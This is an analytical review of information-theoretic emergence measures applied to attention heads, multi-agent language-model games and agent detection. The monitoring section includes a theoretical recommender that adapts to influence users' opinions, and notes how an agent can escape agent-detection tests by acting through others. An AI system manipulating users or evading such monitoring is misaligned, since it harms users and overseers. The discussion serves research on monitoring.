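In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied language models with the method that Luppi and colleagues had used to find the gradient in the human cortex. They treated attention heads as the parts in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and experts as the parts in DeepSeek V2 Lite.

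They gave the models 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing an empathetic dialogue, and generated 100 tokens in reply to each. At every token they recorded the length (L2 norm) of the vector each head or expert produced. This gave each head or expert a signal over 100 steps, similar to the signal a brain scanner records from each region over time.

They then applied integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to every pair of parts across consecutive tokens and ranked the parts by synergy relative to redundancy, as in the brain study. In all the models, parts in the middle layers tended to be more synergistic, and those in the early and late layers more redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle region a synergistic core.

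These ranks are relative, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 in every model, so the curves do not show how much synergy there is or whether it exceeds redundancy.

A fixed feature of the transformer design could produce such a pattern without any learning. To check this, they examined saved stages of Pythia-1B, a model with a public training history. At the earliest stages the ranks looked random across the layers. The peak in the middle then appeared gradually and stabilised. This is good evidence that training produces the pattern, at least in that model. They did not plot performance alongside the pattern, so it is unclear whether the core forms before, with or after the improvement in a skill such as arithmetic.

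The links between heads also resembled those in the brain study. The network of synergistic links had high global efficiency, meaning that short or strong routes connected most pairs of heads. The network of redundant links was more modular, with each head linked mainly to others in its own group.

Studies of other types of network provide some support for a link between synergy and combining information. Riedl and Rosas cite a 2024 study by Alexandra Proca and colleagues, in which synergy increased as networks learned more varied tasks, and tasks that required combining several inputs depended on synergistic neurons. They also cite work on image generators, where synergy between parts of a prompt indicated that the model had to combine them into one picture.

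### Switching off the core

Ablation tests whether a model depends on the parts a measure identifies. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off heads or experts one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the results with those from five random orders. After each step they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next-token predictions had changed. For example, if the intact model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the damaged model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.53 bits. They gave both models the same preceding text so that early differences could not accumulate.

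In a second experiment, they left the parts running but added random noise to their weights, then tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In the models with attention heads, they added the noise to either the 25% of heads with the highest synergy, a redundant group, or a random group.

| Experiment | Synergistic parts | Random parts | Redundant parts |
|---|---|---|---|
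| Switching parts off: change in predictions | Larger | Smaller | Not compared |
| Adding noise: loss of accuracy on MATH | Largest | Intermediate | Smallest |
| Reinforcement learning: accuracy on MATH | Highest | Lower, g ≈ 1.4 | Lowest, g ≈ 5.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning: accuracy on MATH | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The study graphs the losses from both kinds of damage but does not give the numbers. The direction was the same in all four models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Riedl and Rosas go further and call the core "causally necessary" for abilities that require integration.

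These experiments show that the models depend heavily on the selected parts, but not that synergy is the reason. The selected parts lie mostly in the middle layers, while the random ones come from every layer and the redundant ones mainly from the early and late layers. If the middle layers mattered more for mathematics for any other reason, the results would look the same. One control is to compare high-synergy and low-synergy heads within the same layer. Another is to damage randomly chosen heads from the middle layers and see whether performance falls as much.

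Earlier studies reached different conclusions about the importance of the middle layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite some in which models lost little performance when researchers removed some of these layers, and others that found the richest representations there. They suggest that the removal studies used tasks too simple to need integration. If so, damaging the core should harm mathematical reasoning much more than grammar correction. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues already had prompts of both kinds, so comparing the effects by category would test this. Such a difference would support the proposed role of synergy better than a large average effect does.

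### Training the core

The last two rows of the table come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues trained only the most synergistic half of the attention heads, only the most redundant half, or a random half, with five runs of each.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own solutions, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The two methods were expected to differ because earlier research had associated supervised fine-tuning with memorisation and reinforcement learning with generalisation.

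The g in the table is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among runs, with a correction for small samples. A value of 5.0 means that the difference is very large compared with that spread, but the difference itself can still be small. If accuracy typically varied by half a percentage point between runs, a g of 5.0 would be a difference of only 2.5 points.

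The comparison with random heads is less certain, because with five runs in each group, a g of 1.4 is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is also the more useful comparison, because the redundant heads might be a poor choice. About half of any random selection belongs to the synergistic half, so one would expect an intermediate result if the position of the heads matters for any reason.

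Riedl and Rosas take the contrast between the two kinds of training as a sign that synergistic representations need reinforcement learning to be beneficial. But a significant result in one experiment and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the effects differ. With five runs, the test could have missed a modest advantage under supervised fine-tuning. The training material also differed, since reinforcement learning used the training problems of MATH and supervised fine-tuning used a separate collection, OpenMathInstruct-2. A direct comparison would use the same problems for both and test whether the advantage of the synergistic heads is larger under reinforcement learning.

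For reinforcement learning, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also reported each run's best result from several checks on the benchmark. Because the results are noisy, choosing the best one makes the average accuracy higher than a check at a fixed time would. They did this for all three groups, so it is unlikely to explain the order of the groups.

### Whether the core is brain-like

The comparison with the brain treats successive tokens as moments in time. A brain region's activity physically continues from one moment to the next, but a transformer recalculates every head's output for each new token, using stored information about the earlier ones. The model also runs through all its layers for each token, so much of the interaction between early and late heads happens within one step, and a comparison between successive steps can miss it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that time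 in a transformer can be interpreted in several ways. Repeating the analysis with layers as the time steps would show whether the pattern depends on using tokens.

The input text can also make two heads' signals persist or change together even if neither head affects the other. Many heads may respond to whether the current token is a noun, a digit or a comma, and grammar relates each token to the next.

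Persistence is a serious confound in the brain scans, and it could also create an apparent core here if the output lengths of middle-layer heads vary more slowly than those of outer-layer heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe no control like the scrambled signals in the brain study. A comparison with the early training stages of Pythia-1B does not replace such a control, because training could change the heads' persistence as well as their interactions.

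It is also unclear which redundancy function produced the results. Riedl and Rosas say the study, which Rosas co-wrote, used minimum mutual information, but its methods section gives Williams and Beer's original measure. Both functions compare only amounts of information, so the persistence problem arises with either.

Measuring pairs is a practical choice, since even the 128 attention heads of Pythia-1B form 341,376 triplets but only 8,128 pairs. However, a layer that appears redundant when its heads are measured in pairs could contain a great deal of synergy among three or more heads.

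Reducing each head's output to its length removes still more information. Two vectors of the same length can point in different directions and affect later layers differently, so a head's output could change in an important way without changing the measured signal. The study also omits the multilayer perceptrons, which contain many of a transformer's weights and may store factual knowledge. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list both limitations.

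Part of the resemblance has a simpler explanation. Early layers sit near the incoming text and late layers near the outgoing token, just as sensory and motor areas sit near a brain's inputs and outputs. Parts that handle the same input or output are likely to share information, which makes them redundant. Parts in between have more opportunity to combine information. Many systems that learn a complicated mapping from input to output might therefore develop the same pattern without using similar methods. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues favour interpreting the resemblance as convergence on a general principle of intelligence. To support that interpretation, they would need to find the pattern in capable systems but not in incapable ones with the same arrangement of inputs and outputs.

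They do offer predictions that could test whether the likeness is more than superficial. For example, stimulating the brain's synergistic regions should make it harder for a person to apply a learned rule in a new context, but no harder to carry out the original task. The two maps could resemble each other even if this prediction were false.

### Predicting in both directions

Other researchers call a model brain-like when its activity predicts the activity of neurons, but such claims can also depend on how they analyse the data. An influential 2021 study by Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 and similar language models predicted brain responses better than competing designs. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* attributes this result partly to how the study divided its data. Splitting neighbouring moments of a recording between the training and test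 sets lets a model benefit from their similarity. When the later team kept continuous stretches together, models like GPT-2 no longer consistently beat the alternatives, although all the language models still did better than fixed lists of word meanings.

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025), of York University in Toronto, compared image-recognition networks with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that helps to recognise objects. The usual test measures how well a network's units predict each neuron. They also measured how well the neurons predict each unit. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026.

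Predicting neurons from network units can give very different results from predicting network units from neurons. Suppose a network has one unit that responds to shape and another that responds to texture, while every recorded neuron responds only to shape. The network predicts all the neurons perfectly, but the neurons predict only the shape unit, so the network contains information about texture that the recorded brain activity lacks.

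The animals and the networks viewed 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers also used 300 versions in other styles, including outlines and drawings. Networks that did well on the usual test explained about 50% of the variation in neural responses, but many of their units could not be predicted from the neurons. When Muzellec and Kar compared one monkey with another, each animal's neurons predicted the other's about equally well.

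They interpret the difference as a real mismatch between networks and brains. The comparison between monkeys supports this but does not settle it. The recordings from both animals are noisy and cover only a small sample of neurons, so we would expect similar results in both directions. A network's units have no noise, and researchers can record all of them. A matching control would add comparable noise to a network and sample only some of its units, then test whether comparing it with another network still shows the imbalance.

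The link with behaviour is harder to attribute to noise. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found that the units best predicted from neurons were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how accurately humans and macaques would distinguish objects. Units that the network seems to share with the brain are therefore more useful for predicting behaviour. This gives the reverse test an external check, which the synergistic core still lacks.

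The match also depends on what the animal is doing. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from monkeys that either viewed images passively or used them in a task. The networks predicted the neurons' responses better during passive viewing, even though their designers had optimised them to recognise objects. During the task, prediction accuracy fell more for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared than for those at 70 to 100 milliseconds. The later responses probably depend more on feedback within the brain, which these networks reproduce poorly.

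Training can reduce the imbalance. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports a method that controls how a network spreads its activity across many dimensions. The method raised a combined score for prediction in both directions from about 20% to 31%. The neurons became much better at predicting the network, but the network became worse at predicting the neurons. Removing some of the features that neurons cannot predict therefore does not necessarily make a network better at predicting neurons.

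## Experiments with groups of language model agents

The parts in a measure of emergence can be as small as attention heads or as large as whole agents. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly receives information and acts on it. Suppose ten agents each state a number in every round of a game. The ten numbers are the microstate, one round is the time step, and the macro variable is calculated from all ten numbers, for example as their sum.

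Groups of agents are in some ways easier to study than brains or single networks. Each agent has its own instructions and history, so the division into parts is less arbitrary, and an experimenter can run hundreds of similar groups that differ only in their instructions. The experimenter must still choose a macro variable. If the task has a numerical goal, the group's distance from that goal is a natural candidate, but a group that writes software has no such obvious number.

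Conversation is harder to measure because it consists of words rather than numbers. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how predictable one speaker's words are with and without the other speaker's earlier messages. The difference is a form of transfer entropy. In 300 conversations where one person asked another for a charitable donation, it averaged 1.70 bits per token from the persuader to the listener and 0.05 in the other direction. The experiments covered pairs of speakers and student essays, but the same calculation could run on the messages of a group of agents.

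### A game without communication

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) avoided the problem of language by studying agents that cannot talk to one another. Ten agents each propose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum must match a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the sum was too high or too low. They don't know each other's guesses or the size of the group. Robert Goldstone and colleagues had developed the game for people, who can solve it reliably by taking on specialised roles.

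On a project page with the same title, Riedl (2026) gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents guess 5, their sum of 50 is too low, and if they all guess 6, their sum of 60 is too high. Agents with identical strategies will alternate between the two. To reach 55, they have to make different guesses, for example with five guessing 5 and five guessing 6. A single agent that could choose any total from 0 to 500 could find the target in at most nine attempts by halving the remaining range each time, so the difficulty comes entirely from dividing the task among agents. Riedl does not claim that a group does better than one agent.

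He first ran 7,150 games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using groups of 3 to 15 agents. Each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. For the main experiment he chose groups of ten and ran 200 in each of three randomised conditions:

- In the plain condition, agents received the rules, their own past guesses, the feedback and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
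- In the theory-of-mind condition, named after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. The instruction mentioned possible roles, such as guessing higher or lower, and told agents to complement the group.

The last instruction nearly describes the solution, so any division of labour that follows it is weak evidence that agents would divide the work if nobody had suggested it.

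### Scores and shuffles

Riedl subtracted a tenth of the target from each of the ten guesses. With a target of 55, a guess of 6 becomes +0.5. These deviations are the parts, and their sum, the group's error, is the macro variable V. Because the games are short, he reduced each value to "high" or "low" to have enough data for every combination. But the ten reduced deviations don't fully determine whether the sum is high or low. V can therefore contain information missing from the recorded parts, which could raise Ψ.

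He calculated the synergy between pairs of agents and Ψ, two of the three tests that Riedl and Rosas describe, and added a test of triplets. I₃ is the information that three agents' present guesses carry about the group's next error. G₃ is how much of this the best pair among the three cannot supply:

G₃ = I₃ − (information from the most informative pair)

Each group's score is the median over its 120 triplets. Riedl also divided I₃ by the entropy of the error and called the result Total Stability. The error is high about as often as it is low, so its entropy is close to 1 bit and Total Stability is nearly identical to I₃.

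He used two kinds of shuffled data as null models. The first swaps guesses among agents within each round, which keeps the group's error but destroys lasting roles. The second cuts the game into two-round blocks and changes the order of the blocks. Subtracting the typical score of the shuffled data from the real score gives a corrected score with less bias from short recordings.

The paper's main text says the second shuffle preserves each agent's behaviour over time while breaking the alignment between agents, but the appendix describes moving the blocks for all agents together. That would keep agents aligned within each round and break up each agent's own sequence. Agents that ignored one another could then score above the null just because their guesses persisted, in the same way that the average velocity of ten unconnected animals has a positive Ψ.

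### Synergy and stability in the three conditions

The table gives the main results for GPT-4.1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Test | Plain | Personas | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Corrected Ψ above zero | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
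| Corrected I₃ above zero | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Corrected G₃ | Slightly positive | About zero | About zero |

Synergy exceeded the null in all three conditions, but the evidence was weakest in the theory-of-mind groups. The project page nevertheless describes those groups as having strong and sustained "emergence capacity", the name for the pairwise test. The paper's figures support that description only under some of its alternative analyses. For example, when Riedl used just the first ten rounds, Ψ was significant only in the theory-of-mind condition (p = 0.028).

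Ψ was individually significant at the 5% level in only about 3.5% of groups, fewer than chance alone would produce, but when Riedl combined the p-values of all the groups, the result was below 10⁻¹⁶. In groups of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, a similar share (3.3%) were individually significant, yet the combined p-value was 1. The combined result therefore depends heavily on p-values above 0.05, and the tests of the corrected scores are easier to interpret.

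The conditions differ much more clearly in the triplet results. I₃ was above zero only in the theory-of-mind condition, where significantly more groups had a high I₃ than in the other conditions. G₃ was about zero, so the third agent added no information beyond what the best pair already provided. Riedl concludes that agents coordinated by aligning in pairs with the overall feedback, which made the group predictable but its information largely redundant.

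A corrected score of zero doesn't establish that the other groups are chaotic, as he describes them. If a group alternates perfectly between too high and too low, its next error is completely predictable, so its uncorrected I₃ can be as high as 1 bit. But every block of two rounds is the same, so reordering the blocks changes nothing and the corrected score is zero. Groups stuck in a regular oscillation, the typical failure in this game, could therefore have the same corrected score as chaotic ones.

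Riedl tested for roles separately, using a statistical model of whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses at a different rate. More groups showed such differences with personas than without, and still more did in the theory-of-mind condition. The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this. For example, one agent guessed 8 to cover the lower numbers in case others chose 9 or 10. Neither the particular personas in a group nor their variety had a detectable effect on success or synergy.

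### Shared goals and divided work

Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group would find the target, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). The effect of synergy on the odds of success was larger in groups with more redundancy. Each additional unit of redundancy multiplied the odds ratio for synergy by about 1.27, and each additional unit of synergy did the same to the odds ratio for redundancy.

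For example, if the target is 55 and all ten agents guess 5, they learn that their sum of 50 is too low. If they all respond by guessing 6, they overshoot. If they have different roles but ignore the feedback, five might go up to 6 while the other five go down to 4, and the sum stays at 50. They succeed if they all treat "too low" as a reason to raise the total, but only five guess 6 and the others stay at 5. The shared response to the feedback is redundant information, and Riedl associates synergy with the division between agents that change their guesses and agents that don't.

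The regression does not show that this is what happened. Riedl randomised the instructions but not the amounts of synergy and redundancy, so something else about a group could affect both these amounts and its success. Unsuccessful groups also play for longer and have more time to develop structure. Riedl removed this serious source of error by calculating both quantities from the first ten rounds only. About 23% of groups had finished by then, and he reweighted the remaining groups to compensate.

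The theory-of-mind instruction changed how groups behaved, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. In a further analysis, the instruction appeared to improve performance indirectly, by increasing synergy, but the estimated effect was small and just short of significance (p = 0.053). This result is also hard to reconcile with the main pairwise test, in which theory-of-mind groups had the fewest significant results.

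### What the randomisation supports

Riedl randomised the conditions, so the higher I₃ in the third is good evidence that the instructions caused the change, but weaker evidence that reasoning about other agents was responsible. The third set of instructions also told agents to think carefully, step by step, which might have led them to change their guesses more gradually and so made the group's error more predictable. A control group could receive an equally long instruction to think carefully about its own past guesses. No condition used the theory-of-mind instruction without personas, so the experiment can't separate the instruction's effect from the effect of combining it with personas.

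The shared feedback is a bigger problem for interpreting the synergy. Suppose two agents are each equally likely to guess high or low, and their sum is too high only when both guess high. Each lowers its next guess when told "too high" and raises it otherwise. Even if neither agent knows that the other exists, their next guesses then depend on an AND gate of their present guesses, which has 0.5 bits of synergy under either of the redundancy functions that Riedl used. Riedl and Rosas warn that shared cues can produce apparent synergy, and that complex joint behaviour does not establish an equally complex mechanism.

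Riedl addressed this with a functional null model, a simulated agent that follows the midpoint strategy exactly and ignores the other agents. Groups of these agents oscillate unless the target is divisible by the number of agents. He measured how far the language model agents departed from this baseline and recalculated the scores. The median corrected Ψ fell from 0.187 to 0.110 but remained significantly above zero, so the midpoint strategy explains only part of the original score.

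The pairwise test was less stable. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, the p-values for synergy above the null depended on what he had first removed from the data:

| Removed from the data | Plain | Personas | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's steady trend over time | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| The simulated agent's behaviour | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

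Riedl considers the second row the stricter test and emphasises that only the theory-of-mind groups passed it. He attributes their failure on the test in the first row to sparse data. But the two methods rank the conditions in opposite ways, and the p-value of 0.025 would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three conditions. The result therefore justifies another experiment, with the functional null chosen in advance.

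The functional null also leaves some explanations open because its agents are identical and deterministic, while real agents vary and may have their own habits of responding to feedback. Subtracting one common strategy doesn't remove those habits. A stricter null would simulate agents with the same randomness and range of habits as the real ones, but no reasoning about others. Another would give a group the feedback recorded from a different game. The agents would still share a signal, but their guesses could no longer influence it or one another, so any remaining synergy would have to come from the signal or from the agents' own persistence.

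### Other models and other tasks

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Their success rates were:

| Model | Plain | Personas | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas raised the success rate in every model, but adding the theory-of-mind instruction lowered it in three of the four. Agents running on Qwen3, a reasoning model, often got stuck in loops trying to reconcile the midpoint strategy with feedback that also depended on guesses they couldn't see. Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

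The larger models also showed signs of synergy, though not on every test. For I₃, Riedl reports one result for each of these models, combined across conditions, so the evidence that stability rose only in the theory-of-mind groups comes from GPT-4.1 alone.

The game is also very simple. Each agent's action is a single number, and agents can affect one another only through the feedback, which has two possible values until the group succeeds. Agents that send messages, share files or assign one another work can coordinate in many more ways, and their tasks may have no group error to use as V. Riedl acknowledges that one task can't establish when groups of agents develop synergy in general.

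### Pairs of people and AI systems

Riedl and Rosas based their elimination argument about human–AI pairs on *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), a study of 667 people in which Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama 3.1 8B by 23. The argument infers synergy indirectly, by setting limits on the other three portions. In a footnote, Riedl and Rosas add that the study also estimated a PID formally and found synergy above zero. That estimate is more direct evidence, though it still depends on a redundancy function. People who were better at inferring others' perspectives did better when working with AI but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann measured this skill but did not assign it, unlike the instructions in the group experiment, so it may not have caused the better results.

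## Detecting agents and monitoring AI systems

A high emergence score indicates that a system is organised at a larger scale than its parts, but does not show whether the system is an agent. An agent's internal organisation lets it sense its surroundings, choose between actions and act towards a goal. A whirlpool keeps its shape while water flows through it, but it has no goal. A thermostat has only a few parts, yet it senses the temperature and switches a heater on and off to keep a room warm.

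### One matrix for a thermostat and a whirlpool

Suppose a crude thermostat turns the heater on if the room was cold one step earlier, and off if it was warm. The room is warm if the heater was on one step earlier, and cold otherwise. A leaf, meanwhile, circles clockwise in a whirlpool, passing through the north-west, north-east, south-east and south-west quarters in turn. Two yes-or-no questions describe each system:

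| Step | Room warm? | Heater on? | Leaf in the south? | Leaf in the east? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

After step 4, both systems return to step 1. They have the same transition matrix and the same division into parts, so they score the same on every measure in the three families. Effective information (EI), for instance, is 2 bits for both. A longer recording wouldn't distinguish them, because the two recordings would stay identical.

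The thermostat and the whirlpool differ in how they came about, which the matrix does not show. Somebody built the thermostat to keep the room warm, and would have built it differently if the heater had worked another way, whereas the whirlpool was not designed to carry the leaf through each quarter.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, but the norms governing that behaviour have different origins. A designer or user sets the thermostat's target, while a cell's processes maintain the organisation that makes those processes possible. The paper reserves "agency" for systems that also anticipate possible futures and adjust how they interact with their environment accordingly. The origin of a goal matters less for monitoring AI, because a program that competently pursues a harmful goal is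 dangerous even if its developer supplied the goal.

### Looking for a boundary

One proposed bridge from organisation to agency is to find the right scale first and then look for boundaries at that scale. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft from February, sets out four steps:

1. Compute EI for many coarse-grainings of the system.
2. Choose the one with the highest EI.
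3. At that scale, find the simplest network of communicating subsystems that reproduces the observed behaviour.
4. Treat clusters with strong internal connections and weak external ones as agents.

The boundary around such a cluster is its Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside statistically. If μ is the inside, b the blanket and η the outside, then:

p(μ | b, η) = p(μ | b)

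Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. For example, someone in a windowless room might get news only by telephone. If we know everything said over the telephone, also knowing today's weather doesn't help us work out what that person believes the weather to be. The draft divides the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards.

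The draft claims that in systems under selection pressure, Markov blankets form at the scale where EI is highest. It argues that selection favours systems that control their own future, and that such control requires reliable dynamics and a clean boundary. It contains no experiment or proof to support this claim.

Early in its argument, the draft defines a subsystem's causal power as the share of uncertainty about the future that knowing the subsystem removes, I(Future; A) / H(Future). By this formula, a barometer would have considerable causal power, because its reading carries information about tomorrow's weather, even though it has no influence on the weather. The draft then equates high causal power with low uncertainty about the environment, but a subsystem can be well informed about its environment without affecting it.

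The second and third steps are also hard to combine, because maximising EI gives a grouping of whole-system states, while a blanket separates variables. The best grouping of Hoel's eight-state chain has two macrostates, or one bit, so the inside, the blanket and the outside could only be copies of one another. Even with more macrostates, the transition matrix doesn't determine the variables, as the relabelled coins showed.

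The procedure can be tested on the one transition matrix that the draft prints in full, as an illustration. The matrix has four states and an EI of 1.23 bits. No grouping of the states exceeds 1 bit, so the procedure would keep the microstates. The draft gives no independent way to tell whether they contain an agent.

### Blankets around things that aren't agents

Even if the two searches converged, a blanket would mark an object, which may not be an agent. The idea comes from the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that anything that persists behaves as if it were reducing the mismatch between its expectations and its surroundings. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) notes that a thing with a blanket may be a microscopic particle, a planet or a human being.

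The clearest demonstration is a program that finds blankets from data. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, gave it recordings of the small components of several simulated systems. The program labelled each component at each moment as part of an object, its boundary or the environment:

| System | What the program labelled as an object |
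|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that pass on a swing | Usually the moving balls, on whichever side they were |
| A burning fuse | The flame as it travelled |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point that loops chaotically around two centres | The point, when it was near one of the centres |
| A cell-like swarm of particles | Five objects, including two forms of membrane and two of nucleus |

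These are mostly sensible ways to divide up the systems, but none of them identifies an agent. The program sometimes found other solutions. In Newton's cradle, it treated the stationary balls as the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. With the fuse, it chose the burnt section. Beck and Ramstead ran each analysis at least ten times and kept the best-scoring result. They say that a blanket indicates only a possible division of the system, and that a system has exponentially many blankets. To choose between them, they prefer labels that give the simplest description of the whole system.

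Their labels can change over time, which earlier methods didn't allow. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) criticised Friston's 2013 procedure for relying on an arbitrary setting and for not explaining why blankets found at successive moments should count as the same one. Monitoring AI agents would raise the same question whenever one agent handed its work to another.

Timing causes a subtler problem. Suppose a fair coin toss sets the blanket bit at every step, and a bit inside and a bit outside each copy the blanket's previous value. The inside and outside bits never interact directly, but they are always identical, so they share 1 bit of information even when we know the blanket's present value. Only knowing the blanket's whole history separates them, so Beck and Ramstead define blankets over histories. The working draft's definition mentions only states.

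Researchers also disagree about what a blanket is. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries such as a cell's. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) credits them with exposing the danger of using Pearl blankets to support claims about Friston blankets. *The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that both are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one static and the other changing over time. The distinction still matters in practice, because a blanket in a model fitted to a group's message logs shows only that the model can be simplified there. Someone would have to intervene on the group to find out whether the boundary limits what its members can do.

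### Changing the consequences of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would set a different price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

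Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It steps left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Stepping right therefore gets the cheese with probability:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Stepping left succeeds with probability 0.30. An experimenter can change the ice, the location of the cheese or both, and give the mouse time to learn about the change:

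| Chance of going the intended way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it steps right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |

If the mouse's rule follows the last column, its step is a decision. To separate goals from means, the experimenter cuts a variable off from its effects and checks whether the rule still responds to it. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse whose position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse will stop adapting to the ice, so position is only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is, so getting the cheese is the goal.

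This test can separate the thermostat from the whirlpool, but only if we treat the thermostat's designers as part of the system. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so the device alone isn't an agent. Designers who knew about the cooler would have wired the thermostat to switch it on in a hot room, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat trained AI systems similarly. A training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the resulting frozen policy generally doesn't count as one.

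Language models complicate that conclusion. Their weights are frozen after training, but the instructions and results they read can describe new consequences of their actions. If someone tells a coding agent that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and the agent stops using it, the agent has adapted as the definition requires. Kenton and colleagues mention that language makes it easy to inform people of such changes.

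Their test has also revealed mistakes in safety analysis, though only in theoretical work. Earlier researchers had proposed a recommendation system that would have no incentive to change its users' opinions, because it aimed for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues asked what would happen if people reacted differently to recommendations. A user model trained on past clicks would change, and so would the system's policy. The system would therefore be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, which the original diagram did not show.

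Some of its limits matter especially for groups of AI agents:

- Agents with the same goal appear as one. In a game where a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, the procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. It would do the same to the ten agents in Riedl's number game. That might suit someone looking for a collective agent, but it would also absorb any people who shared the goal.
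- An agent can escape detection if it benefits only through the reactions of others. In one example, an agent's choices improve its own results only by changing how a second agent behaves, and the procedure misses the first agent.
- The answer depends on the variables. If the model of the mouse left out the cheese, position would appear to be the goal. A standard learning system made up of an "actor" and a "critic" contains two agents in a detailed model and one in a coarser model.

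The test also requires experiments in which someone changes how the world responds, lets the system adapt, and measures its new policy over many trials. This is feasible in a simulation, but a log of what a system did on one occasion isn't enough.

Other definitions set different requirements. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues and requires that an agent can represent how actions relate to outcomes. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines an agent by whether its internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and choices in a decision problem, regardless of how the system came to exist. Under that approach, even a machine without outputs can count as acting, though its "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

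### Changing rules and ideal agents

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, set a lower bar, which they say an agent must clear but a system can clear without being an agent. They sort systems by how the response R depends on the input I:

| Class | Rule | Simulated example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The response is the input, scaled up or down | A thermostat switch |
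| II | A fixed rule transforms the input and can use memory | A memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on past current |
| III | The rule changes in response to its own earlier outputs | A memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity |

Only Class III systems can be agents. In these systems, R = T(I), where T is a rule that updates itself after each response.

The simulations show how to recognise the classes from outside. When Kagan and colleagues applied a regularly varying input and plotted output against input, the thermostat switch produced straight lines. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, a sign of memory. The adaptive memristor's loop drifted, which they interpret as evidence that its rule was changing.

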